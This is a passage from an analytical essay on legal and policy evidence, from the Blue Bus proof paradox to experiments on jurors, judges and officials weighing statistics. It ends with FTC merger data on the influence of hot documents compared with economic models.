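Suppose Blue buses cause 80 of 100 accidents like Mrs Prob's. A court that always holds the Blue Bus Company liable gets 20 cases wrong, and one that never does gets 80 wrong. If verdicts should be as accurate as possible, the mock jurors are making a serious mistake. But most philosophers and lawyers who write about such cases defend the jurors' reluctance, few of them on the grounds that statistics are less accurate.

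Thomson's defence depends on causal links. In Thomson's example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and the driver knows only that Red Cab operated six of the ten taxis in town. If a witness said the taxi looked red, the taxi being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had just thrown its drivers a drunken party, the party would explain the accident. Thomson calls both kinds of evidence individualised because each has a causal link to the claim that a red taxi was responsible, which the six-in-ten figure lacks.

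Thomson favours individualised evidence because a causal link, when it holds, guarantees that the verdict is true, though Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic. A jury that relies on the six-in-ten figure has good reason to think Red Cab responsible, but if it is right, it is right only by luck. Thomson compares this with a lottery in which someone holds five of the hundred tickets. A friend can be 95% sure that the person will lose, but doesn't know it, and shouldn't tell the person to throw the tickets away.

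This account also covers the tyre tracks, even though they have a causal link to the accident. A bus with a certain tread killed the dog and left the print. But each company has some buses with that tread, and the print does not depend on which company owned the bus. Thomson makes a similar point about a murder suspect with four rare features that a hundred men share. The witness's description is individualised evidence that one of the hundred committed the murder, but only a calculation of probability connects this particular suspect to the crime.

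Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, replies that Thomson may have described what knowledge requires without showing that the law should require it. American federal courts instruct civil jurors to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, without requiring them to know that it is true. Thomson admits finding it very hard to say why individualised evidence should make people more willing to impose liability.

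David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a different argument in 2012, which Ross explains in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a grey bus had hit the dog, a witness with good eyesight would probably have said so. The traffic figures would still have counted against Blue, so a verdict based on them would have been the same whether or not it was true.

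Enoch and colleagues add that this matters in practice because it affects incentives. In another standard hypothetical, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There are no tickets, so the organisers can't tell who climbed the fence, but any given spectator is 50.1% likely to have done so. If that figure were enough to win a lawsuit, the organisers could win against any spectator, including those who had paid. Paying would then give no protection against being sued, so people would have less reason to pay. Requiring evidence that depends on what each spectator did, such as a photograph of someone on the fence, would make honest spectators safer.

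Ross points out that sensitivity is too strict a requirement for courts. A false verdict can never be sensitive, because the court has reached it even though it is false. But if several convincing eyewitnesses all make the same honest mistake, a court that believes them has arguably done nothing wrong. Similarly, if a witness to the Blue Bus accident seems reliable but, unknown to everyone, is colour-blind, the testimony is not sensitive, though no one in court could tell.

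Krauss argues that the defenders of reluctance think too much about defendants. When a court refuses to act on good statistics, an injured person goes without compensation. But the rodeo case creates a difficulty, since the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect from every one when only 501 owe anything. Krauss suggests making each spectator pay in proportion to the probability that they owe it, or about half the price of admission. Under the same rule, Blue would pay 80% of the damages from 100 bus accidents and Grey would pay 20%. Each company's total would match the harm it caused, although neither would pay the right amount in any single case.

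American courts have already done something similar. When patients could not show which manufacturer had made the drug that harmed them, courts in California and New York divided liability by market share. Krauss also gives examples from discrimination, antitrust and pollution cases, where individual proof may be impossible. A company that had poisoned thousands of people might never have to pay if each had to prove the source of their illness.

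### What courts do with statistics

In *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, Allen and Smiciklas (2022) reject the premise of the debate, arguing that American law has no general aversion to statistics and that even a naked statistic can support a verdict if it is reliable. Courts have upheld convictions in which DNA was the only evidence of who committed the crime. They have also let prosecutors prove that a letter was mailed by showing that the office usually mailed its letters.

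On this view, courts that reject numbers usually do so because the numbers are bad. In the Californian case *People v. Collins* (1968), the prosecution claimed that only one couple in twelve million would share a list of features with the robbers, such as a yellow car and a blond ponytail. The prosecution had no factual basis for the probabilities behind that figure. Allen and Smiciklas consider *Smith v. Rapid Transit* an insignificant case, and note that the law has changed in the decades since. In 2014, the Massachusetts court that decided *Smith* called fingerprint evidence "necessarily probabilistic" and still found it sufficient for a conviction.

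Allen and Smiciklas also complain that the hypotheticals misdescribe trials. In an experiment, the 80% figure is taken as true, and there is no other evidence. In court, Mrs Prob would have to show where the figure came from and why it applied to that road at that hour. The jury might also wonder why she had not obtained the companies' timetables or questioned their drivers.

Missing evidence of this kind can change the probability. Suppose the 80% figure is correct, but a plaintiff who looks further would find nothing useful in 20% of cases where Blue is responsible and in 90% of cases where Grey is. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, which reduces the odds that Blue is responsible from 4 to 1 to about 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 47%. A juror who reasoned this way would be right to reject the claim, but should also report a probability of 47%. The participants in the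 experiments said about 80%, so missing evidence could explain the Wells effect only if many of them were repeating the figure they had read.

The experiments and the case law disagree less than they seem to. Allen and Smiciklas describe what the law allows juries to do, while the experiments concern what people choose to do. Jurors may be reluctant to rely on a statistic even when the law allows it.

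### A naked statistic is not an economic model

In a merger case, a naked statistic would be something like "80% of past mergers between two of three competitors raised prices." A merger simulation, whatever its flaws, contains evidence specific to the merger because it uses measurements from the market in question, including where the merging companies' own customers go when prices rise.

Thomson explicitly accepts that numerical evidence can be individualised. If the racial composition of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the disparity and the rejection of a job applicant. A regression that finds higher prices in cities where only one of the merging companies operates has a similar causal link to the dispute, because the lack of competition between them could explain the higher prices. Thomson's argument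 therefore gives a judge no general reason to discount economic models.

A sound simulation is also sensitive to the facts. If few customers saw the merging companies as alternatives, the data would show it and the model would predict a smaller price rise. An economist who would report harm whatever the data showed produces an insensitive result, but that is a reason to distrust the economist, just as it is a reason to distrust an executive who always boasts about prices.

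The concentration index is closer to a naked statistic than the simulation is. The market shares describe the companies in the case, but the inference from high shares to higher prices relies on what tends to happen in concentrated markets. In the cases that Peruzzi describes, judges fell back on the index when the models conflicted, though they might have been uneasy about it if they shared the mock jurors' reluctance. The comparison is loose, because a legal presumption supports the index and nothing similar supports the traffic figures, but it suggests that the Wells effect is a poor guide to merger rulings.

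The Blue Bus experiments show that people may refuse to act on a statistic even when they understand and accept it, but they don't show how people treat a statistic they can't follow.

### Jurors and expert probabilities

Experiments on forensic evidence are somewhat closer to the problem of models, because an expert presents the number. Goodman's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* (1986), tested competing theories about how jurors respond. Some lawyers feared that jurors would be too impressed by the numbers because mathematics seems precise. Others expected jurors to misunderstand the numbers, or to ignore them because they are duller than anecdotes.

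Goodman gave 233 psychology students a criminal case in which the defendant's blood type matched blood from the crime scene. Different groups read that 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of people had this type, and another group received no figure. A rarer blood type should be stronger evidence against the defendant. If the guilty person is certain to match and the laboratory makes no mistakes, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the frequency, which gives 10 for the most common type and 1,000 for the rarest.

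Suppose the other evidence has left a juror 20% sure of guilt, or at odds of 1 to 4. Assume also that whoever left the blood committed the crime. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Share of people with the blood type | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 5% | 20 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.6% |

Goodman's students failed to distinguish between some of the frequencies, and all the groups gave the probability evidence less weight than Bayes' rule required. They also made many errors when answering questions about the figures. But they gave the frequency evidence more weight than the other, simpler facts in the case.

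Some of the apparent underuse could be sensible. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1% of people whose blood doesn't match, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 91 for the rarest type and from 100 to about 50 for the 1% type. A juror who suspects laboratory mistakes therefore has good reason to treat the two results similarly, just as a judge who suspects an economist of shaping a model has good reason to discount a confident prediction.

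In a second study, Goodman gave 223 jurors a summary of an arson case that depended on samples of petrol. An expert gave the frequency of a match either as 1 in 1,000 or as 0.1%, and some jurors also saw a visual aid showing the test results. Neither the number format nor the visual aid significantly affected verdicts. The jurors gave significantly more weight to the expert who presented scientific evidence than to the expert who did not, which is evidence against the idea that people find science too dull to use.

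Some jurors in the arson study applied the civil standard of proof, and others applied the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The two groups were about equally likely to find arson. Like the Blue Bus results, this suggests that people do not reach a verdict by estimating a probability and checking whether it exceeds a legal threshold.

Goodman concluded that courts had less to fear from jurors overusing numbers than some judges supposed. That supports one part of the asymmetry, that statistics receive too little weight. To support the comparison with documents, an experiment would also have to show that jurors give documents more weight than they give equally strong statistics, because people who are cautious about all evidence would underuse both a blood test and an email.

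### Can jurors recognise a bad study?

In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) tested whether members of the public notice when an expert describes a study whose design is too weak to support its conclusion. They gave 248 people eligible for jury service a case summary in which an expert described a psychological study. Some read about a valid study and others about a flawed one.

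Suppose a researcher asks children leading questions about an event that never happened, and 40% of them say it did. If the researcher didn't ask other children neutral questions, the study has no control group, and nobody can tell how much of the 40% is due to the leading questions. If there is a control group but its members are older, the study has a confound, because age might explain the difference. And an interviewer who knows which result the researcher wants may influence the answers, which is experimenter bias.

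*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) used the same three flaws in a simulated child sexual abuse case. A defence expert told 223 people eligible for jury service about a study of witness memory and suggestibility. They rated the valid study higher than the one without a control group, but not higher than the studies with a confound or experimenter bias. Jurors can therefore notice some flaws, but they seem to miss some important ones.

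Jurors who miss a flaw in a study usually trust the study too much, which is the opposite of what the asymmetry predicts. But a juror who knows that some research is bad, and can't tell which, might reasonably give every study the same moderate weight, which would be too little for good studies and too much for bad ones. Such a juror might give a sound merger simulation too little weight compared with an email, even without preferring emails as evidence.

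*I Spy with My Little Eye* measured how people rated the quality of the research, but a higher rating might not change the verdict. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, participants read short case summaries with research of varying quality, and the quality did not affect how guilty they thought the defendant was. The researchers warn against concluding that quality doesn't matter. Their cases had no opposing arguments or deliberation, and the research always favoured innocence. Participants also had no other evidence to weigh against the research, so the experiment could not show whether a document would have influenced them more.

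### What a direct test would need

No participant in these experiments had to choose between a readable company document and an equally strong complex model. A test would need at least four versions of the same case, one with a simple document, one with a complicated document, one with a simple statistic and one with a complicated statistical model. If the simple document and the simple statistic were both more persuasive than the complicated versions, complexity would be the likely cause, whereas people would appear to prefer documents over statistics if both documents were more persuasive than both statistics.

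The evidence in each version would also have to deserve the same weight. Researchers could set the strength of the evidence in the case itself, as Goodman did with the blood types, and compare participants' answers with Bayes' rule. Or they could follow Wells and adjust the versions until participants give them the same probability, then see whether the verdicts differ. The second method would miss part of the asymmetry. If people overrate an email as evidence about a merger, their probability estimates will already reflect that, and matching the estimates would hide it.

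Ordinary mock trials also leave out features of real trials that could help jurors with complex evidence. *Individual versus group decision making* describes an experiment that included some of them. Participants assessed two experts, only one of whom had strong research, so the researchers could score their decisions for accuracy. The researchers varied the cross-examination and had participants decide both individually and in groups. They also switched which side had the better research and which actor played which expert, to separate the effect of the research from that of the actor. A similar design could replace one expert with an executive's email and the other with an economist's simulation, to test directly whether jurors weigh the two differently.

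## Whether training changes how judges and officials use statistics

Judges and officials, unlike most mock jurors, weigh evidence for a living, and some have studied economics or statistics. Comparing that group with colleagues who haven't is one way to test whether lack of expertise explains the limited influence of models.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges criteria for deciding whether to admit expert evidence. These include whether a theory is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong, and how often the expert's method gives a wrong answer. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges to learn whether they found these criteria useful and, separately, how well they understood them. A judge can consider error rates useful and still misread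 one. For example, if a laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1% of innocent people, a defendant who matches doesn't necessarily have a 1% chance of being innocent.

In an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24% thought that judges "usually" understand the economic issues in a case. But economists may be inclined to doubt a judge's understanding when the judge has rejected their model, and the survey can't show whether the judges decided wrongly.

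### Economics courses for judges

Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, used court records to look for the effect of training. They collected 714 American antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006, 641 from federal district judges and 73 from the administrative law judges who hear the Federal Trade Commission's in-house cases. They searched each decision for 14 terms, including "regression", "economist" and "expert report", and counted it as complex if it used at least one of them and simple if it used none. This is a crude measure, since a single mention of an "expert witness" was enough to make a decision complex.

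Judges counted as trained if they had attended a course at George Mason University's Law and Economics Center. The course lasted two and a half weeks, and its teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. It covered basic economics, such as how competitive markets work and how to value future income, so it would not have taught judges to check a merger simulation.

| Decisions | Number | Appealed | Reversed, if appealed |
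|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 222 | 50.5% | 27.7% |
| Simple | 492 | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| By a trained judge | 97 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| By an untrained judge | 617 | 35.5% | 23.7% |

Much of the difference in appeal rates between trained and untrained judges comes from the in-house cases, which administrative law judges decided. None of those judges had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions. Among district judges alone, the appeal rate was about 28% for untrained judges and 23% for trained ones, which reduces the gap from 13 percentage points to 5.

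Baye and Wright also used a regression to control for the year, court, type of case and type of plaintiff. Parties appealed district judges' decisions 9.6 percentage points more often in complex cases than in simple ones. In simple cases, they appealed trained judges' decisions 9.5 points less often than untrained judges', a result significant only at the 10% level. In complex cases, training had no significant effect.

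In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Wright (2008) wrote that the course may have helped judges with the simple cases, which made up about two-thirds of the sample, but apparently did not prepare them for sophisticated economic evidence.

The result for complex cases is too imprecise to show whether training helped. The study estimated that training raised the appeal rate by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points lower to 29 points higher. Training could have helped as much in complex cases as in simple ones without the study detecting it. There is even less data on mergers, since trained judges wrote only two of the 78 merger decisions and none of the decisions in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission.

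### What an appeal reveals

Baye and Wright treat an appeal as a sign that the judge may have got the economics wrong. Both sides have usually hired economists who can spot a mistake, and an appeal costs money, so a party is more likely to appeal if it thinks it can show an error. In antitrust, the legal question is often an economic one, such as whether a merger will reduce competition.

But parties also appeal because of the money at stake. Suppose an appeal costs $1 million. A company that stands to gain $100 million should appeal if it has more than a 1% chance of winning, while one that stands to gain $2 million needs more than a 50% chance. Companies also hire more experts when more money is at stake, so complex decisions could attract more appeals even if judges understood every model perfectly. Baye and Wright acknowledge this problem, and their control for the type of case only partly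 addresses it.

A bad decision may also go unappealed because the parties settle, or because the judge writes so confidently about economics that the loser gives up. Reversals are a more direct sign of error than appeals, but the 13.6% reversal rate for trained judges represents just three reversals in 22 appeals.

Even a perfect measure of error would not show which evidence persuaded the judge. A judge could set aside both sides' models, rely on an email, and reach a decision that nobody appeals.

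### Judges who choose to be trained

Judges chose whether to take the course. Those who spent two and a half weeks studying economics may have been more curious or careful than their colleagues, and might have had fewer appeals even without it.

Baye and Wright tried to rule this out by adding controls for antitrust experience, postgraduate degrees and the party of the president who appointed the judge. The results hardly changed, but none of these controls measures curiosity. Prior antitrust experience had almost no effect on appeals, which they took as a reason to doubt that specialised courts would improve decisions.

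Critics also worried that the courses attracted conservative judges and taught them free-market doctrine. Wright, who worked at George Mason University, replied that training reduced appeals in simple cases by about 10 percentage points for appointees of both parties. Wright also argued that indoctrination would have affected complex cases as well as simple ones. This argument is weak because the estimate for complex cases is so imprecise.

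The sample also includes 31 decisions by judges who took the course only later, and these make a better comparison group. Those judges chose training too, so comparing their decisions with those of judges who had already taken it would remove some of the difference in curiosity. But 31 decisions are probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Econometrics for civil servants in Pakistan

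Random assignment solves the selection problem. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, ran a randomized experiment with about 200 recruits to Pakistan's senior civil service, whom they call deputy ministers. The recruits had passed an examination that about 15,000 people take each year.

Each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data, and a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book they received. Officials who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose the self-help book had an 85% chance of getting theirs. Because the researchers knew what each person had wanted, they could separate the effect of the training from the effect of interest in it. Both groups wrote two essays about their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed it in an online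 workshop.

The training improved officials' understanding. Four to six months later, the econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on the civil service academy's research methods assessment and 0.5 higher on its public policy assessment. The academy ran these assessments for its own purposes, so officials had little reason to tailor their answers to please the researchers.

It also changed what evidence they wanted. On a five-point scale, they rated the importance of quantitative analysis about 1.5 points higher than the self-help group did, while their opinion of qualitative evidence stayed the same. The researchers then asked how much they would pay for different kinds of information about deworming schoolchildren:

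- **A randomised trial:** Trained officials would spend about four times as much public money on one.
- **A comparison of schools with and without deworming:** They would spend about a third less public money on this, and half as much of their own.
- **Advice from a senior official:** Training made no significant difference.

Mehmood and colleagues tested whether training affected decisions by asking officials to choose between deworming and computer labs for schools in a small city. They recommended the labs to everyone, so that anybody trying to please them would choose labs. They then presented a trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. The share of trained officials who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from officials who had expected an effect smaller than 13%, as it should if they were responding to the evidence. In the self-help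 group, the trial had almost no effect on beliefs.

In slides with the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report effects on official duties a year after the training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by trial evidence and recommended three times as much money. Their recommendations did not change for policies without such evidence. The researchers filed their entry in a public trial registry (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022) after this experiment had ended, so it isn't evidence that they chose these outcomes in advance.

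This is the strongest evidence that expertise affects how officials use statistics, but it doesn't show that training makes people trust every kind of statistic more. The course taught officials that randomised trials are better than simple correlations, and they became less willing to pay for correlations. Nobody can assign mergers at random, so a regression in a merger case often compares places that differ in many ways. A judge who had taken this course might therefore trust the regression less than an untrained judge would.

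The officials also read only a few sentences giving the trial's main results, which are about as easy to read as an email, and didn't have to work through a model. The experiment shows that training can make people act on a clear statistic, but a merger simulation would be much harder for them to understand.

Mehmood and colleagues ran a second experiment with 230 tax officers. Some received a one-page summary of a trial showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, and the others received a one-page summary of a correlational study with the same conclusion. The two summaries are similarly easy to read, so the experiment should show whether training helps officials judge the quality of evidence. As of January 2023, the researchers had collected the data but not analysed them.

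### Officials who receive research without training

Officials can use research without taking a course in statistics. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited randomly selected Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what trials of such letters had found, and each mayor left with a short printed brief. The researchers later checked whether the towns were sending letters.

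In the comparison group, 32% of towns sent the letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a town sent them by 10 percentage points after 15 to 24 months. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the probability by about 4 points. The mayors may have responded to the trial results, or they may only have learned that the letters existed. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well.

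A second experiment measured how much weight officials gave to statistics. In it, 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own town. They then learned the result of a randomly chosen trial and could revise their estimate. On average, they moved about a third of the way towards the result. Mayors with a university degree moved further, though they may have differed from other mayors in other ways.

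Individual responses varied widely around the average. About 28% of officials did not change their estimate, and 15% moved it away from the result. Some of these responses may be due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but probably not enough. They moved their estimates 33% of the way towards the results of trials with about 125 participants, and 46% of the way towards those of trials with 1,420 or 4,667. If chance were the only source of error, someone who moved 33% of the way for 125 participants should have moved about 85% for 1,420. A shift smaller than that can still be reasonable, because a programme may work differently in another town however many children the researchers studied.

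### Whether experts handle uncertainty better

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared government officials with aid-agency staff and researchers, most of whom they recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effect of a programme and showed how sure they were by spreading probability over a range of possible results. They then saw invented study results and gave new estimates. Vivalt and Coville varied both the results and the width of their confidence intervals.

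Under Bayes' rule, the fraction of the distance a person should move towards a new result is

*k* = *v*₀ ÷ (*v*₀ + *v*₁),

where *v*₀ is the variance of the person's original estimate and *v*₁ is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study reports 4. If the two variances are equal, the official should move halfway, to 3. If the study's variance is nine times as large, the official should move only a tenth of the way, to 2.2.

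Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also responded more to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. By the end they were too confident, with ranges 31% narrower than Bayes' rule implied.

Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between the three groups, although the researchers presumably knew the most about statistics. Government officials did initially expect larger effects, with more confidence, despite being less familiar with the programmes. Only about a fifth of the 400 participants were government officials, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

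These biases are not a general distrust of statistics. A judge who ignored confidence intervals would give a predicted price rise of 5% much the same weight whether the economist's range ran from 4% to 6% or from −5% to 15%. The judge would then trust the less precise estimate too much, and perhaps the more precise one too little.

The way researchers present a result can help. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. This required no training, and people who don't know what a confidence interval means can still see that 2,000 children are more than 100.

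Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, also tested a change in how information is presented, rather than training. They asked US government officials how much various programmes were worth. The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so doubling a programme's impact would raise its valuation by only about 26%. For members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, which implies an increase of about 16%.

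One decision aid showed two programmes side by side, and another combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised officials' elasticity by 0.20. With them, doubling a programme's impact would add about 44% to its valuation. Toma and Bell also found evidence that officials respond weakly to impact partly because complex information is hard to assess. This supports the idea that complexity is itself a problem, even when all the evidence is statistical.

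The World Bank's blog post on the study, *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, reports that officials who said they had experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than the others. Self-reported experience is a poor measure of skill, but this result and Vivalt and Coville's suggest that familiarity with research does not by itself make people good at weighing numbers.

### Newer experiments and the missing comparison

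Rojas and Scartascini (2025), in *Debiasing policymakers*, consider courses in behavioural economics for officials, partly because it isn't always feasible to redesign the decisions they face. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) tested such a course with public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. Participants were randomly assigned to take a seven-question test before or after the course, and those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. That is a large gain in knowledge and reasoning, but a test linked to a course is weaker evidence about later decisions than the funding recommendations in Pakistan are.

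*What policymakers want* (2026) comes closest to comparing verbal with numerical evidence. In this experiment, policymakers saw descriptions of two programmes and said which, if any, they would recommend for a pilot or for full implementation. The evidence for a programme came from a focus group, a correlation, a before-and-after comparison or a randomised trial. The researchers also varied other features, such as the cost and the number of participants, to measure how much each affected the recommendation.

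A focus group reports what people said, much as a company document does. But a good trial is better evidence that a programme works than a focus group is, so an official who prefers the trial is right. The participants saw only a short description of each kind of evidence, so neither was hard to follow.

None of these studies tested how judges or officials weigh a company document against an economic model. The experiment in Pakistan shows that lack of expertise can keep officials from using good statistics, since training changed their understanding, the evidence they asked for and the policies they chose. But it doesn't show that a trained judge would rely less on the chief executive's email. Training might help the judge see that a simulation is sound, or how much of the predicted price rise depends on the choice of demand curve.

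## Sixteen years of US merger investigations

The Federal Trade Commission considers company documents and economic analysis together when it decides whether to oppose a merger. Its *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) reports those decisions for fiscal years 1996 to 2011, along with some of the evidence that staff reported in each case. The figures can show whether the commission acted more often when it had a hot document, but not whether it was right to act, because they don't include later prices.

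### How staff coded the files

When the commission is worried about a proposed merger, it sends the companies a "second request", a demand for more documents and data. It did this in 464 cases over the sixteen years, of which 264 were mergers between competitors and had enough information on market structure to use. *Bush, Clinton, Bush* (Coate 2009) says that the agency's lawyers and economists generally write separate analyses for the commissioners, who must then be ready either to ask a court to block the merger or to let it proceed. Malcolm Coate, an economist at the commission, was also the main author of the 2013 data report.

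The data come from the staff's memos to the commissioners. Two people read each memo separately, and a third settled any differences. The readers looked for hot documents only in full investigations of three or fewer markets, because memos on mergers involving more markets, such as one between grocery chains that overlap in fifteen towns, rarely discuss each market in detail. That left 186 investigations covering 258 markets.

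A document counted as hot if it predicted that the merger would harm competition, through higher prices or otherwise. The prediction didn't need a figure and could include words such as "likely" or "possible". A memo could also count if it said that the author's firm had been forced to drop a planned price increase because the other company had recently entered the market. A document that only described the two companies as close competitors did not count, because something else might still prevent a price rise. The chief executive's email in the hypothetical merger would have qualified easily.

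### How often the commission acted

The commission "acted" in a market if it sought a remedy there, such as the sale of part of a business, or if the companies abandoned the deal after a full investigation.

| Staff finding | Action with the finding | Action without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot document | 25 of 28 markets (89%) | 150 of 230 (65%) |
| Strong customer complaints | 111 of 114 (97%) | 53 of 122 (43%) |
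| Easy entry for new competitors | 0 of 45 (0%) | 175 of 213 (82%) |

The figures for complaints leave out purely retail markets, where the customers are mostly individual shoppers who seldom complain to the agency.

Staff reported hot documents, such as damaging emails, in only 11% of the markets. The commission acted in 175 markets, and 150 of them had no hot documents.

Customer complaints were more common and more closely linked to action. They are also easy to read, so this link could reflect a preference for simple evidence. But a customer who buys from both merging companies knows something about how easily it could switch to a third, and staff counted a complaint as strong only if they found it credible.

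If new competitors could enter quickly, profitably, and on a large enough scale to undo a price rise, the commission always left the merger alone. Staff seem to have relied on concrete facts to judge this. *An Overview of Transparency at the Federal Trade Commission* (Coate, 2009) covers 138 investigations, and staff found entry easy in 29 of them. In 27 of those 29, the file contained evidence that a company had entered the market or was planning to. Staff calculated the profitability of entry in only a few cases.

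### Allowing for the number of competitors

The commission acted 24 percentage points more often in markets with hot documents than in markets without them, but part of that gap comes from differences in the number of competitors. All but one of the hot-document markets had four or fewer significant competitors before the merger, and the commission usually acts in such markets even without hot documents. The markets without hot documents include 41 whose starting number of competitors, such as five or seven, doesn't occur in the hot-document group. The commission acted in only five of those 41, which lowers the average for their group.

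A fairer comparison asks how often the commission would have acted in the 28 hot-document markets if it had treated them like other markets with the same number of competitors:

| Competitors before and after | Action with hot documents | Action without hot documents | Expected actions in the hot-document markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 10 of 10 | 61 of 63 (96.8%) | 9.7 |
| 3 to 2 | 6 of 7 | 53 of 65 (81.5%) | 5.7 |
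| 4 to 3 | 8 of 10 | 27 of 47 (57.4%) | 5.7 |
| 6 to 5 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 14 (28.6%) | 0.3 |
| Total | 25 of 28 | | 21.4 |

The expected rate is 21.4 out of 28, or about 76%. The actual rate was 89%, so the difference shrinks from 24 points to about 13, or between three and four extra actions in sixteen years. Most of these came from mergers that reduced four competitors to three, where the commission's decision was least predictable.

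With only 28 markets, a difference this large could arise by chance. If hot documents made no difference and each market had the expected rate for its row, the commission would still act in at least 25 of the 28 markets about 6% of the time. The result also depends on the measure of market structure. Grouping the markets by HHI after the merger, instead of by number of competitors, gives an expected rate of 72% and a difference of 17.5 percentage points.

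The same calculation for strong complaints gives an expected rate of 74%, compared with an actual rate of 97%. The difference falls from 54 percentage points to 23, which is still much larger than the difference for hot documents.

Ease of entry may explain more of the remaining 13 points. The published tables don't show whether any of the three hot-document markets that the commission left alone had easy entry, but the effect can be calculated from them for either case. If none did, hot documents raised the rate of action by only about 2 points, from 88% to 89%, among markets with difficult entry and the same number of competitors. If all three did, the increase was about 13 points, from 87% to 100%.

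This adjustment may remove too much. Staff judged how easy entry was, and a damaging email might have made them less willing to call it easy. Some of the email's influence would then be counted as an effect of entry.

### Coate and Ulrick's regression

A regression can allow for several of these factors at once. Coate and Ulrick (2005), in *Transparency at the Federal Trade Commission*, used the first eight years of the data, which include 128 markets with information on hot documents. The commission acted in 89 of them. Their model, called a logit, has the form

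log(odds of action) = *a* + *b* × hot document + *c* × complaint + other terms,

where "hot document" is 1 if staff reported one and 0 if they did not, and "complaint" works the same way. The other terms cover concentration, the number of competitors and the industry. A hot document multiplies the odds of action by *e*^*b*, so a multiplier of 1 means that it makes no difference.

Complaints had a large and statistically significant effect. Using a version of the model that excluded the easy-entry cases, Coate and Ulrick calculated the chance of action for a merger that reduced four competitors to three and raised the HHI by 400 points to 3,000. The chance was 32% without strong complaints and 90% with them.

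The estimated effect of hot documents was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Coate and Ulrick found this surprising, given the raw figures, and traced it to an outlier. They went back to the memos and identified three markets, in two mergers, where staff had accepted that the company for sale was failing. Such a company can't pay its debts and has looked for another buyer without success, so a merger may do no harm that its collapse wouldn't do anyway. One of the three markets had a hot document. Without them, the results changed in all four versions of the model:

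| Version of the model | Odds multiplier, all markets | Odds multiplier, failing firms removed | Significant after removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and complaints | 0.7 | 5.3 | At the 10% level |
| The same, plus difficulty of entry | 0.4 | 16 | At the 5% level |
| Easy-entry markets excluded | 0.7 | 3.0 | No |
| Easy-entry and complaint markets excluded | 0.3 | 1.5 | No |

Removing the failing firms was reasonable. If the commission allows a merger because the company would otherwise close, its decision reveals little about how much weight it gave an email. But the researchers looked for an explanation only after they saw an odd result, and even with those firms removed, hot documents were significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the four versions. Hot documents also became marginally significant when the researchers kept the failing firms and removed twelve retail markets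 instead.

The instability is due to the small number of cases. Staff reported hot documents in 20 of the 128 markets, and the commission acted in all but two of those, so one market could change the result. Even the multiplier of 5.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 34. At the lower end, a hot document slightly reduces the odds of action, and at the upper end it makes action almost certain in an otherwise evenly balanced case.

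Information about the documents improved the model's predictions only slightly. Market structure and industry alone predicted the commission's decision correctly in 82% of markets. Adding complaints and hot documents raised this to 87%, and adding difficulty of entry raised it to 92%. Someone who always guessed that the commission would act would have been right 70% of the time.

### Staff decided what was hot

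The coders worked from the memos, so they could count a document only if the staff mentioned it. Lawyers who want the commission to oppose a merger have good reason to quote the chief executive's email, while lawyers who recommend closing the case might leave it out or explain it away. Some of the link between hot documents and action could therefore exist because staff wrote up the evidence to fit a decision they had already made.

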